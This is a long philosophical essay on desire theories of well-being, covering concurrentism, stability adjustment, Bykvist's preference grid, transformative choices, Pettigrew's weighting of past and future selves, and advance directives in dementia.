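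Philosophers have used the word "concurrentism" for answers to several different questions, including whether a desire has to last until its object comes about and how much a person gains when it does. Mariqueo-Russell uses the name "simple concurrentism" for an answer to the second question. On this view, the benefit is proportional to the strength of the desire at the moment of fulfilment, and the harm of frustration works in the same way.

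Simple concurrentism is attractive because it fits the thought that a person's good should appeal to her, and because it applies a single standard to every creature that has desires. It may also explain what Sidgwick called Dead Sea apples, things that disappoint people as soon as they get them. A concurrentist can say that the desire vanished just before it was fulfilled, so the person never had the desire and its object at the same time. William Lauinger has objected that in some cases a person still wants the thing as she gets it and yet gains nothing.

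One problem arises if satisfying a desire benefits a person in proportion to the desire's strength at that moment. In a burst of road rage, a driver may want very much to shout at another motorist, while his desire to finish writing a book is moderate but has lasted for years. If the first desire has strength 9 and the second has strength 4 on the day he finishes, shouting does him more than twice as much good as finishing the book. The benefit of finishing also depends on his mood when he types the last page. If his desire stood at 6 that morning and dropped to 2 by the evening, finishing in the evening would do him a third as much good as finishing in the morning, although the book and the years he spent on it would be the same.

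A concurrentist could reply that shouting is bad for the driver overall, because it may frighten his children or leave him ashamed for the rest of the day, and so frustrate many of his other desires. That is often true, but even with the windows closed and nobody else in the car, when the shout would have no such effects, it would be hard to believe that it did him more good than the book. Mariqueo-Russell's explanation is that desire theories appeal to people because they tie well-being to the attitudes people most identify with. Those are usually long-standing desires, whose strength rises and falls over the years, while the desires people feel alienated from are more often short-lived. A theory based only on the moment of fulfilment will therefore tend to give too little weight to the desires that made it attractive.

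### Felt strength and real strength

Concurrentists may question whether the driver's desire is strong at all, even though it certainly feels strong. How strong a desire feels may be a bad measure of how much the person wants the thing. If so, the desire to shout could be weak and the desire to finish the book strong and steady, and the theory would rank them correctly.

Mariqueo-Russell agrees that the two kinds of strength are distinct. Suppose someone means to pay off a credit card but forgets until the bank fines her. She wanted to pay all along, although she felt no desire to for a week. Someone who has given up smoking may take a cigarette because the craving feels overwhelming, even though his desire to stay off cigarettes is stronger. Most employees want to keep their jobs, but they rarely feel that desire until someone threatens to dismiss them. If a desire were only as strong as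 it felt, they would have almost no desire to keep their jobs for most of the year.

The distinction makes the problem less common but doesn't remove it. Some passing desires may be as strong as they feel. Concurrentists would have to show that none are, and that real strength, unlike felt strength, barely changes. Much of the variation in surveys of values and risk attitudes was noise, which helps their case, but such surveys don't measure how steadily a writer wants to finish a particular book. If even a few desires are brief and strong, simple concurrentists have to accept that fulfilling them can be worth more than fulfilling aims held for a decade.

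### Five thousand fulfilments in a football match

A desire's strength can also change while a person is getting what she wants. On a rollercoaster, she may be eager at the start, reluctant on a steep climb and moderately keen near the end. Simple concurrentists have to say which of these strengths determines the benefit. In a footnote that Mariqueo-Russell quotes, Heathwood answers by defining a desire as something that occurs at an instant, or over a very brief interval. Each such desire has one strength, so the ride is a series of fulfilments whose values the theorist adds up.

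Mariqueo-Russell's objection concerns how fulfilled desires are counted. If an interval lasts a second, a person who wants to play football and does so for ninety minutes has 90 × 60 = 5,400 fulfilled desires. A climber who wants to reach the summit of Everest has only one, because reaching it takes an instant. If the two desires are equally strong, the match is worth 5,400 times as much as the summit. Halving the interval doubles the footballer's total to 10,800 but leaves the climber's at one, so the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of interval.

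Heathwood could answer that the climber goes on wanting to have climbed Everest, and that this desire about the past is fulfilled for every second of the rest of her life. This would narrow the gap for most climbers. Mariqueo-Russell replies that even if the world ended just after the match or just after the ascent, it would still be absurd to value the match thousands of times more highly. A more realistic case is a writer who finishes her book at eighty-nine and dies that week. It is hard to believe that the value of finishing it depends mainly on how many seconds she has left to be glad of it.

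### Averages and durations

Mariqueo-Russell instead proposes considering the whole history of a desire. Its average strength over that history determines the size of the benefit, so one bad evening has little effect. How long the person has held the desire then magnifies the benefit, so long-standing desires generally count for more than passing ones.

These two principles leave open how to combine strength with time. Simply multiplying them gives far too much weight to time. Rage at strength 9 for ten minutes, or 0.0069 of a day, scores about 0.06. A desire to finish a book that averages 4 over three years, or 1,095 days, scores 4,380, which is about 70,000 times as much. Mariqueo-Russell therefore suggests that each extra unit of time should add less than the one before, perhaps eventually nothing. An illustrative formula of this kind, which is not in the paper, is:

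value = average strength × (1 + log10(1 + days held))

The logarithm rises by roughly one each time the number of days grows tenfold. For the rage it is 0.003, so shouting scores 9 × 1.003, or about 9.0. For the book it is about 3.04, so finishing scores 4 × 4.04, or about 16.2. Finishing the book scores higher, as it should, and the burst of rage still has some weight.

The ranking depends on how quickly time adds value. If we use the same formula but measure time in years instead of days, the rage still scores 9.0, but the book scores only 4 × (1 + log10(4)), or about 6.4, so shouting again ranks higher. The general form of the theory therefore doesn't settle which ranks higher. A theorist has to choose a rate, and she will probably choose it because it favors the book.

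Mariqueo-Russell denies that the theory is arbitrary. Every desire theorist has to say how strength bears on well-being, and picking the moment of fulfilment is a choice too. The long view also fits a range of cases and the idea that a person's good should reflect the desires she most identifies with. This is a fair defence of using averages and durations in some form, but it doesn't help with close comparisons, where different rates will favour different options.

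Combining averages with diminishing returns also produces a result that is hard to accept. If a woman wants to finish a novel at strength 8 for three years, finishing it is worth about 32 on the illustrative formula. If she had also wanted to finish it at strength 1 for the ten years before that, her average over the thirteen years would fall to 34/13, or about 2.6, and the value of finishing would fall to about 12. The decade of mild interest makes success less valuable to her, even though she wants the novel at least as much at every point as she did in the first case. Plain multiplication avoids this because extra years of desire can only add to the total, but it also made the book worth 70,000 bursts of rage.

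### Waiting, rising and lapsing

If satisfying a desire is worth more the longer someone has had it, people can apparently improve their lives by putting things off. Mariqueo-Russell considers someone who wants to go for a run sometime during the day. On the illustrative formula, satisfying a desire of strength 5 that she has had since seven in the morning is worth about 5.1 if she runs at eight and about 5.9 if she waits until seven in the evening.

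Some delays may work like this. A plan to climb Everest can begin as a whim and become, over decades, part of how a climber thinks of herself, and the ascent may mean more to her for that reason. But staying thirsty longer doesn't make a glass of water better for the person who drinks it. Mariqueo-Russell answers that the thirsty person also wants to be free of discomfort, and waiting frustrates that desire. He also distinguishes desires for immediate fulfilment from desires that can be fulfilled at any time within a longer period. A child who wants to open her presents now is frustrated every day until Christmas, and the harm grows as she waits. The runner's desire is of the second kind, so it is not frustrated until the day is over.

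These answers work better for thirst than for the run. The runner's desire allows any time that day, so waiting until the evening doesn't frustrate it, yet Mariqueo-Russell accepts that the delay makes her run more valuable. The increase is small, but its source is hard to see. The climber's case is persuasive because her desire deepens as she organises her life around it, whereas the runner has merely had hers for longer. This suggests that duration adds no value by itself, though it may often be a sign of how much a desire matters to a person.

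A different test compares a desire that rises steadily from 2 to 6 over a year with one that falls steadily from 6 to 2. Both average 4 and score about 14.3 on the formula, although the first person wants the thing three times as much as the second when they get it. Simple concurrentists would put the benefits at 6 and 2. Many people will think the person whose desire rose benefits at least slightly more.

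Mariqueo-Russell suspects that this intuition comes from imagining how the two people feel. The person with the rising desire will probably be more pleased, but desire theorists already deny that feelings determine well-being. They can still count that person as better off, because most people also have a standing desire for pleasure, which the more pleased person satisfies as well. If neither person ever learns that they got what they wanted, this explanation does not apply and the theory treats them alike, which a desire theorist could reasonably accept.

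The skydiver is a harder case. Suppose he wanted to jump for ten years, at strength 8, but has been averse to it for the last thirty days, at strength 9. The old desire scores about 36 and the aversion about 22, so the basic stability-adjusted theory implies that he should jump. Weighing desires by duration and average strength also led Ellie's friends to play rock, and diminishing returns do not always prevent the same mistake. Mariqueo-Russell notices that the basic theory allows lapsed desires to count, and offers a second version, stability-adjusted concurrentism, which counts a desire only if it still exists when its object does. He stays neutral between the two.

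The second version still keeps the man on the ground, but the moment of fulfilment regains much of its old importance. If a faint trace of the wish, with a strength of 0.1, survives until the birthday, the wish keeps nearly its full value of 36, because that value depends on its average strength over ten years. If the trace fades an hour before take-off, the value drops to zero. Mariqueo-Russell objected to simple concurrentism because small fluctuations could have large effects on well-being, and here a smaller fluctuation has a larger effect. The theorist could make the drop less abrupt by reducing a desire's value gradually as the desire fades. But then its strength at the end would matter more than its strength at other times, and rising desires would be worth more than falling ones after all.

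### Values instead of desires

Jason Raibley is also dissatisfied with passing desires, but he does not try to weigh them. On his value-fulfilment theory, a person's well-being depends mainly on realising her values. She values something when she has a favourable attitude towards it and stably identifies with that attitude. Such an attitude usually feels different from one that seems alien. She approves of having it, sees it as part of who she wants to be, and takes it to give her reasons to act. She benefits more from realising a value when the attitude is more intense and when she identifies with it more.

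The angry driver probably does not identify with his urge to shout, so indulging it does him no good on Raibley's theory. On a stability-adjusted theory, it does him some good, though less than the book does. Raibley's theory can also exclude urges that last for years but that the person does not identify with, such as many addictive desires, which a test of duration alone would not exclude. Compulsions are another example. Some people with vertigo feel an impulse to jump from great heights, and it sounds wrong to say that the impulse makes jumping even slightly good for them.

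Mariqueo-Russell answers that acting on the impulse would frustrate far more desires than it fulfilled, and that the impulse may not be a desire at all, since it rarely moves anyone to jump. He also thinks Raibley's theory has a drawback, because babies and many animals may have no values in this sense, yet their lives go well or badly. Raibley therefore has to allow that other things affect well-being, and he does add some emotional states, whereas a desire theorist can use the same standard for the baby and the novelist.

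Raibley has the better account of why the shout and the book differ. The book matters to the driver because he has made it one of his projects, and the years are evidence of that. But Raibley's theory still faces the question of timing, because values also change, if slowly. A man may identify with the family farm for thirty years, plan to die there, and find at sixty that it means nothing to him. He approved of caring about the farm while he cared about it, and he now approves of being free of it. A theorist who counts values has to decide whether his past attachment still counts against selling, just as a theorist who counts desires had to decide about the skydiver's wish.

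## Philosopher or folk fiddler: preferences that depend on the choice made

The man who stopped caring about his farm changed with time, and he knew his new preferences before he had to decide whether to sell. The man wondering whether to get a dog has a harder problem, because his later preferences depend on what he decides. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or move to Sweden and play the folk fiddle for a living. Whichever life he chooses, he will come to prefer it to the other. Bykvist's unmarried man will instead prefer whichever option he turned down. If he marries, he will acquire perfectionist standards that his marriage doesn't meet, so he will prefer being single. If he stays single, his standards will be easier to meet, so he will prefer being married.

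Bykvist credits Phillip Bricker and Allan Gibbard with similar examples. In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker describes a would-be philosopher who can either take his only job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, or drive a taxi in New York. He can't stand the country now, and he would go on disliking it as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer the lowing of cattle to the honking of horns, and he would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a taxi driver.

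Concurrentism does not settle these choices by itself. The man would want to be a philosopher while he was one in Oxford, and a fiddler while he was one in Sweden, so either life would fulfil a desire he still had. He needs some way to compare the two fulfilments. The obvious way is to ask which life he prefers, but he would give a different answer in each place.

### The grid and the contradiction

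Bykvist represents such cases with a grid of numbers. Each row stands for a possible world, one complete way things could turn out, and contains the attitudes the person would have in that world. Each column stands for a life she might assess. A positive number means she favours the life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. Favouring something is more than preferring it to its absence. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but few feel positively about each hour without one.

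To keep the problem simple, Bykvist assumes that the lives are equally long, that the attitudes are towards whole lives, and that in any one world they stay the same from start to finish. He also assumes that the person's attitudes are as rational and authentic as any desire theorist could ask. The case that causes the most trouble, his Case 4, has these numbers:

| | Her life in w1 | Her life in w2 |
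|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in w1 | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes in w2 | 8 | 6 |

Suppose w1 is the world in which a woman stays in her home town and w2 the world in which she emigrates. If she stays, she will feel neutral about her life and dislike the thought of living abroad. If she emigrates, she will like both lives more. She will be glad of her life abroad but think that staying would have been even better.

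Two principles that desire theorists find natural give conflicting verdicts on her choice. Bykvist's World-Bound Well-Being connects desires with what is good: a person's life in a world is good for her if and only if she favours it in that world. His Dominance principle connects preferences with what is better: if she prefers one life to another in both of the worlds where she would lead them, the preferred life is better for her. The contradiction follows in four steps:

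1. Staying is not good for her, because if she stays she will be neutral about her life (0).
2. Emigrating is good for her, because if she emigrates she will favour her life (6).
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so staying is not better than emigrating.
4. She prefers staying if she stays (0 is more than −2) and also if she emigrates (8 is more than 6), so by Dominance staying is better than emigrating.

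The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether the number for the life she leads is above zero, so it does not compare the strength of an attitude in one world with its strength in another. Critics of desire theories therefore have a stronger objection than that the standard changes, because a theory that includes both principles contradicts itself.

Dominance also causes trouble on its own. Suppose the man could also become a boatbuilder. As a philosopher, he would rank boatbuilding first, then philosophy, then fiddling. As a fiddler, he would rank philosophy first, then fiddling, then boatbuilding. As a boatbuilder, he would rank fiddling first, then boatbuilding, then philosophy. Both the philosopher and the fiddler prefer philosophy to fiddling, so by Dominance philosophy is better for him than fiddling. Both the fiddler and the boatbuilder prefer fiddling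 to boatbuilding, so fiddling is better than boatbuilding. But both the boatbuilder and the philosopher prefer boatbuilding to philosophy, so boatbuilding is better than philosophy. Each of his rankings is consistent, yet Dominance implies that each life is worse for him than one of the others.

Some people who reject pure desire theories face the same problem. On an endorsement theory, a person's good consists of things that are objectively worthwhile and that she also endorses. Bykvist gives Stephen Darwall, Ronald Dworkin and Richard Kraut as recent examples, though he isn't sure that all of them would let preferences break ties between equally worthwhile options. Those who would must say which preference breaks the tie between marriage and single life, if the two are equally worthwhile. The contradiction also returns when both principles are restricted to lives of equal worth. Bykvist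 claims in *Well-being in a Flux* (2013) that the result extends to many popular happiness theories. He presumably means theories on which being happy involves a favourable attitude to one's life, since a hedonist who simply adds up pleasant feelings needs neither principle.

### Why information may not bring the selves together

A corrective theorist may hope that the man's possible selves would agree if they knew enough. If the unmarried man learnt that he would be unhappy with marriage once married, he might well stop wanting it. Bykvist accepts that this works when a desire is conditional on its own persistence, like the wish to swim at moonrise only if one still wants to.

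Ideals do not usually carry this condition. A man who thinks marriage sacred may want to be married whether or not he would enjoy it or go on wanting it. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then. Similarly, the philosopher may believe that inquiry is the finest use of a life, and the fiddler may believe it is his duty to keep the old tunes going. The philosopher's ideal is not about contentment, so being told that he would have been contented in Sweden gives him no reason to change his mind.

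The teenage Ellie's demand for rock music at her fiftieth birthday was also unconditional, but her friends could set it aside because she no longer held it. A theorist can't dismiss the philosopher's or the fiddler's ideal in this way, because the man would hold each ideal throughout the life it belongs to.

A theorist could force agreement by stipulating that ideal desires are those of someone who knows all the facts about value and cares only about what is objectively desirable. Every possible self would then want the same thing. But Bykvist points out that the desires are then redundant, because the man's good is simply whatever is objectively desirable. An endorsement theorist gains nothing from the stipulation either. If the two careers are equally desirable, the man's idealised self will be indifferent between them and can't break the tie.

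### Relative, actual and comparative standards

A theorist could remove the contradiction, as philosophers often do, by relativising the claims that produce it. The emigrant's life abroad would then be good for her relative to the attitudes she would have abroad, but not relative to those she would have at home. Bykvist objects that people want to know what is good for them, not just what is good for them relative to some set of attitudes. The man with the two job offers already knows that Oxford would suit the philosopher he would become there, and Sweden the fiddler. A theory that only restates this in relative terms doesn't help him choose.

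Another proposal is to judge the options by the person's actual preferences. If these are the preferences of whichever self he becomes, philosophy is better for him if he becomes a philosopher, and fiddling is better if he becomes a fiddler. He would have to predict what he will do before working out what he should do, and once he has made a firm prediction, he has nothing left to deliberate about. The proposal also gives the unmarried man no advice he could follow.

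Bricker uses an imaginary pill to show another problem with this proposal. Whoever takes the pill becomes the willing slave of a wicked master and leads a miserable life, which he himself rates below zero. The pill also biases him towards the actual, so that he always prefers what happens to anything that could have happened instead. He therefore ranks his miserable life above every alternative. If actual preferences decide what is best, taking the pill was the best thing he could have done. The proposal lacks any check on how satisfied he is with the life he ranks first.

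A theorist can get a single verdict by judging every alternative by the preferences people have in the actual world. If the man actually became a fiddler, his tastes as a fiddler determine how well his life would have gone as a philosopher, however much Oxford would have changed him. Bykvist thinks this gives up one of the main attractions of a preference-based theory, that it adapts to what each person is like. This approach also can't compare the possible lives of a child a couple might have had but didn't, because that child has no actual preferences.

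Economists, and philosophers influenced by them, may prefer to drop World-Bound Well-Being, keep Dominance and speak only of better and worse. This removes the contradiction but leaves the circle of three careers. It also ignores how people feel about the lives they lead. Suppose a woman must choose between two jobs. One would make her so bitter that she would detest both of the lives open to her (−20 each), and the other would make her so cheerful that she would love both (20 each). She would never prefer either life to the other, so a theorist who looks only at comparisons has to call them equally good for her, even though she would hate the one and love the other.

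The chooser might also add up the numbers in each life's column, giving all her possible selves a vote. In the case just described, both columns total zero, so this gives the same wrong answer. It also lets her attitudes in a third life, which she isn't considering, decide between the two she is. Bykvist describes a person who would be neutral about life A and favour life B at 20, whichever of the two she led. The totals are 0 and 40. He then adds a third possible life, in which she would rate A at 50 and B at 5. The totals become 50 and 45, which puts A ahead. Bricker had rejected this kind of poll decades earlier. He has a possible self for every mistake he might have made, and he calls these selves "a pretty shabby lot" whose opinions should not affect how well he has done.

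There is a stronger case for counting regret, since the unmarried man's regret would be part of whichever life he leads. One rule that counts it takes a person's rating of her life and subtracts the amount by which she prefers the best alternative. Suppose again that she would be neutral about A and rate B at 20, whichever she led, but that living B would also make her yearn for an unattainable life, which she would rate at 100. A scores 0 − 20 = −20 and B scores 20 − 80 = −60. The rule therefore ranks A above B, even though she would favour her life in B and would prefer it to A whichever she led. Bykvist attributes this to the rule counting regret twice, since her rating of 20 is already her attitude to the whole of life B, including the yearning.

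### Reading the diagonal

Bykvist's own solution uses only the numbers on the grid's diagonal from top left to bottom right, where each possible self rates the life he leads. One life is better for a person than another if he would favour it more while leading it than he would favour the other while leading that one. The emigrant should go, because she would rate going at 6 if she went and staying at 0 if she stayed. If the unmarried man would rate marriage at −2 once married, and single life at 6 while single, he should stay single. He will sometimes wish that he had married, but he has advice he can follow, which the critic said was impossible. The verdict is the same whichever option he takes, and the ranking cannot be circular because each life has a single number.

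Bricker had reached nearly the same rule in 1980. He judges a life by the preferences of the person who leads it, averaged over that whole life, and concludes that the man should take the job in Wyoming. How the man would have felt about Wyoming if he had been a taxi driver does not affect how well he would live there.

The solution requires the desire theorist to give up Dominance. The theory still makes the emigrant's good depend on her attitudes, but it says that emigrating is better for her even though she prefers staying whichever option she takes. This is a large concession for economists, who work with preferences and often have no use for the idea of favouring something to a certain degree. It is easier to accept for anyone drawn to desire theories by the thought that a person's good should appeal to her, because if the emigrant stayed at home, nothing about her life would appeal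 to her very much.

The theorist must also compare how strongly different possible selves favour their lives. Bykvist sees no difficulty when one self favours his life and the other is neutral or averse, as with the emigrant and the unmarried man. But if the philosopher would rate his life at 9 and the fiddler would rate his at 8, the answer depends on whether they use the numbers in the same way. Oxford might turn the man into someone who says 9 where the fiddler would say 7. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that how strongly a person favours a life can be understood as how strongly he prefers it to something he is indifferent to, so the theory only requires comparing preferences across selves. His opponents also need to make that comparison if they want to say anything about people whose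 possible selves disagree.

That seems enough to defend large differences, since a friend could tell whether the man was thriving in Oxford or merely putting up with Sweden. It gives much less support for choosing between an 8 and a 9, and careers a person is seriously torn between will often be that close.

Bricker also worries that the diagonal seems to recommend taking a pill that would make a person content with whatever happened to him. He replies that such an abrupt change in preferences may amount to the person's death, in which case the contented person would be someone else. This reply would not apply to a gradual change, and if used too broadly it would also count against going to Wyoming.

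### Lives that nobody can picture in advance

To use the diagonal, the man has to know how he would feel about each life once he was leading it. The philosopher L.A. Paul argues that for some choices nobody can know this. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines a woman who has a single chance to become a vampire, of a kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. The woman's friends and relatives have all become vampires and say it is the best thing ever. But the woman has never been anything like a vampire, so she can't tell what it would be like for her.

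Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways such an experience changes someone. It teaches her what the experience is like, which she could not have learnt without it, and it alters her core preferences. A standard decision procedure multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. If she can't assign a value to parenthood, she can't use this procedure. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, concludes that choosing to have a child, or to remain childless, is not rational if the choice rests on the person's projections of what having a child would be like for her.

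Several critics answer that would-be parents know more than Paul allows. According to the encyclopedia entry, Elizabeth Harman points to people who have brought up a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy thinks that babysitting or raising a cat can teach part of what parenthood is like. Nathaniel Sharadin notes that parents lose sleep and money, and that plenty of people know how that feels. Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood is harder than imagining an evening's babysitting only in degree, so someone with a good imagination could work up from one to the other. Paul replies to Harman that a person with experience that close has already been transformed, so having a child would not be transformative for her. This reply protects Paul's argument but reduces the number of people it applies to. The appeal to similar experience is weakest in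 cases such as gaining a new sense, where the person may have had no similar experience.

Other critics accept that the person can't imagine the experience but deny that she has to. The entry describes a mystery box, devised by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems perfectly rational to look. *Expecting the Unexpected*, by the same three philosophers, adds that even partial resemblance to familiar experiences often lets a person assign rough probabilities to how desirable she would find the new one. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's ratings isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like for her, and that an authentic choice about one's own life requires the chooser to supply the values.

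Paul may be right about authenticity, but what is good for the chooser does not depend on that. On the diagonal view, what matters is how much the man would favour life as a fiddler if he led it. Reports from fiddlers who once resembled him are evidence about that, even if he can't imagine the life himself. Paul's argument supports the charge that people cannot know in advance, at least in detail, what is good for them, but not the charge that there is no fact to know.

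The evidence can still mislead him. Sarah Moss, whose argument the entry also summarises, gives an example in which half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who might refuse one can't claim to know that her chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half, because she may belong to the less enthusiastic group. When an experience changes people in unfamiliar ways, she may not even know which groups matter. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, answers that Moss sets the standard too high, because a justified estimate can be good enough to act on before it amounts to knowledge. People surely choose careers this way, although the measurements of how people forecast their own tastes give them some reason to leave a wide margin for error.

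When people praise a choice they have already made, we can also ask why they approve of it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a test on which a government may steer people towards an option if they themselves would judge the steering acceptable. But when the option changes a person's values, she may approve afterwards only because of that change. The vampires could be delighted for the same reason. On the diagonal, their delight counts in full, but the person deciding may feel that her present horror of drinking blood should count for something too.

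### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew's book offers a way to let a person's present values count. He writes that he spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he then valued time with friends more than time with a child, and adopting might reverse that. His character Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. The job would then suit her future values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. On the diagonal, which judges each job by the values she would have if she chose it, she should join the police. Pettigrew thinks that her present values may count as well.

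He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of the group. For beliefs about the facts, she can simply use her own current probabilities. All her selves want the truth, and her current estimate, which already takes account of what she knows about the others, is her best attempt at it. Values are different, because her other selves could fairly complain if she consulted only her own. She therefore gives each self a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values the selves place on an outcome:

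value of an outcome = (weight of self 1 × its value for self 1) + (weight of self 2 × its value for self 2) + …

If she is unsure how things will turn out, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its current probability and adds up the results. Each outcome must specify which selves she would become and what would happen to them. The preferences she would have as a fiddler therefore help determine the value of life in Sweden, and those she would have as a philosopher help determine the value of life in Oxford.

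Suppose the man with the two offers now values fiddling at 6 and philosophy at 5. If he went to Sweden, the fiddler he became would value fiddling at 8, and if he went to Oxford, the philosopher he became would value philosophy at 9. He is certain about all of this and ignores his past selves. If his present self has a weight of 0.8, fiddling is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 and philosophy is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. If his present self has a weight of 0.2, the order changes:

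| Weight on the present self | Fiddling | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 8.2 |

If his present self gets no weight, Sweden scores 8 and Oxford 9, the figures on the diagonal. If his present self gets all the weight, Sweden scores 6 and Oxford 5, and he does what he now prefers. The rule can therefore represent both views and everything in between. But he can't use it to decide until something fixes the weight, since he should go to Sweden if the weight is above a half and to Oxford if it is below.

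The rule also requires a common scale for all the selves, as the diagonal did. According to the encyclopedia entry, Pettigrew tries to match the selves' scales to each other, but work on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. The entry also reports Paul's objection that the rule treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Paul thinks people facing a transformative choice need to see their future selves as themselves, which they find hard to do.

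Pettigrew acknowledges a more technical difficulty and illustrates it with two friends deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni would rate them the other way round. Each is 75 per cent confident that it is the film she would like, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, which is better than the 0 she would get from staying at home. But if they average their ratings of each film before deciding, both films score −1 and they should stay at home. Pettigrew concedes that his rule for selves can also give different answers depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes, although he argues that the problem can be solved.

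### What could fix the weights

Pettigrew thinks reason places very few requirements on the weights, and says that the constraints he does accept are closer to moral ones. He argues, for instance, that nobody has to weight all their selves equally, because doing so could alienate a person from her own decisions. If the man expects to spend forty years in his new career and counts his present self as one year, equal weighting gives his present self a weight of 1/41, or about 0.02. Fiddling then scores about 7.95 and philosophy about 8.90. He would have to ignore his love of the fiddle almost entirely, although his present self is the one who has to pack and leave for Oxford.

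Pettigrew offers considerations that may be useful, rather than rules. Most of them draw on Parfit's idea that people should care more about the selves to whom they are more closely connected, for example by shared memories and beliefs or similar values. A past self may also have made a sacrifice that benefits a later self. Bricker describes a writer who has given his whole life to producing a masterpiece but, as he is dying, stops caring about posthumous fame, just when he has to decide whether to send off the manuscript. His past selves surely have a claim on that decision if sacrifice can earn one. Pettigrew rejects a blanket ban on giving weight to past desires, though Brandt thought it strange to give any weight to what one wanted ten years ago.

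Weighting by connectedness would tend to favour fiddling in Sweden. The man already prefers fiddling, so the fiddler's values are closer to his own than the philosopher's. If he gives his present self a weight of 0.2 when he considers becoming a fiddler but 0.6 when he considers becoming a philosopher, fiddling scores 7.6 and philosophy scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6. Such weighting explains why many people would hesitate before becoming a vampire, however happy the vampires are. It also builds in a preference for staying much as one is, so someone with narrow or unhappy values would have to give the least weight to the selves who no longer held them.

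A weight that depends on closeness to the present changes as time passes. Suppose the man always gives 0.8 to his present self and 0.2 to the other. Before he leaves, fiddling wins by 6.4 to 5.8. Five years later, in either life, the self created by the move has a weight of 0.8 and the self who made the choice has a weight of 0.2. Philosophy now wins by 8.2 to 7.6. He has followed the same rule throughout, but the result depends on when he applies it, as the instability argument leads us to expect. Weights tied to calendar years would avoid this but bring back the forty years in Oxford and the risk of alienation.

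The exact weights matter less when the lives differ more in value. Suppose Bricker's would-be philosopher now values living in Wyoming at 1 but would value it at 9 if he lived there, while he values driving a taxi at 4 now and would still do so if he drove one. Wyoming scores higher as long as his present preferences get less than five eighths of the weight. He can therefore be quite unsure how much his present dislike of the country should count and still have good reason to go.

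## A patient with dementia and her earlier instructions

The man who moves to Wyoming can look back after five years and decide whether he was right to go, but a person who develops dementia may lose the ability to make that kind of judgement. While she is well, she can write an advance directive, which is a set of instructions for how doctors and relatives should treat her once she can no longer decide for herself. But if she later loses her fear of dementia along with her memory, her instructions may conflict with what she then seems to want, and she can't decide which of the two should be followed.

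The best-known example is Margo, an Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in 1991. Her illness had left her "carefree, always cheerful" (quoted in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*). The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that while she was well she had signed a document refusing any treatment that would prolong her life with dementia. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotic tablets would probably cure, and her doctors have to decide whether to give them to her.

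The usual legal answer is to follow the document. According to Agnieszka Jaworska's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person deciding for a patient should honour her directive if there is one, and otherwise try to work out what she would have chosen. They should consider her interests more generally only if they know too little about her to do that. Lawyers first developed this order for conditions such as a persistent vegetative state, in which the patient, unlike Margo, has no present interests that could conflict with her earlier ones.

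A concurrentist would give her the tablets, because she no longer has the desire to refuse them. That answer was convincing for the skydiver and Ellie, but they had reconsidered their old wishes and rejected them. Margo has not reconsidered her wish, and may have lost it only because she can no longer understand what it was about.

### Critical and experiential interests

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying oneself and not being bored. In *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, Bae draws on Dworkin's remarks about tastes to give the example of a casual golfer whose neighbour doesn't enjoy golf. The neighbour isn't making a mistake, and his life is no worse for it. Critical interests concern whether the things one values become real. A parent has a critical interest in her child's success,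 and it can go unmet even if she never hears that the child has failed. Desire theorists who reject the experience machine already accept that people have interests of this kind.

Dworkin's argument for following the directive depends on how long the two kinds of interest last. An experiential interest lapses when the person can no longer enjoy the thing, so there is no point in buying dolls for a woman because she loved them at six. A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, his friends can sensibly look after it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo likewise still has an interest in avoiding an end she considered degrading, even though she can no longer take an interest in it.

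He also thinks that she can't replace it with a new critical interest. That would require autonomy, which he understands as the ability to act on preferences and convictions that are really one's own, and he assumes she has lost that ability. The interests she defined for herself while she was autonomous therefore remain her most important ones. On this view, withholding the tablets respects her autonomy and serves her good, and ignoring her instructions would be crueller than following them.

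Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, had already objected in 1986 to giving past interests this role. Anyone deciding for Margo can affect only her present and future. It may be unfortunate that her earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but nobody can go back and fulfil them for the woman who had them. Margo now enjoys her days, and the dignity she once wanted to protect means nothing to her.

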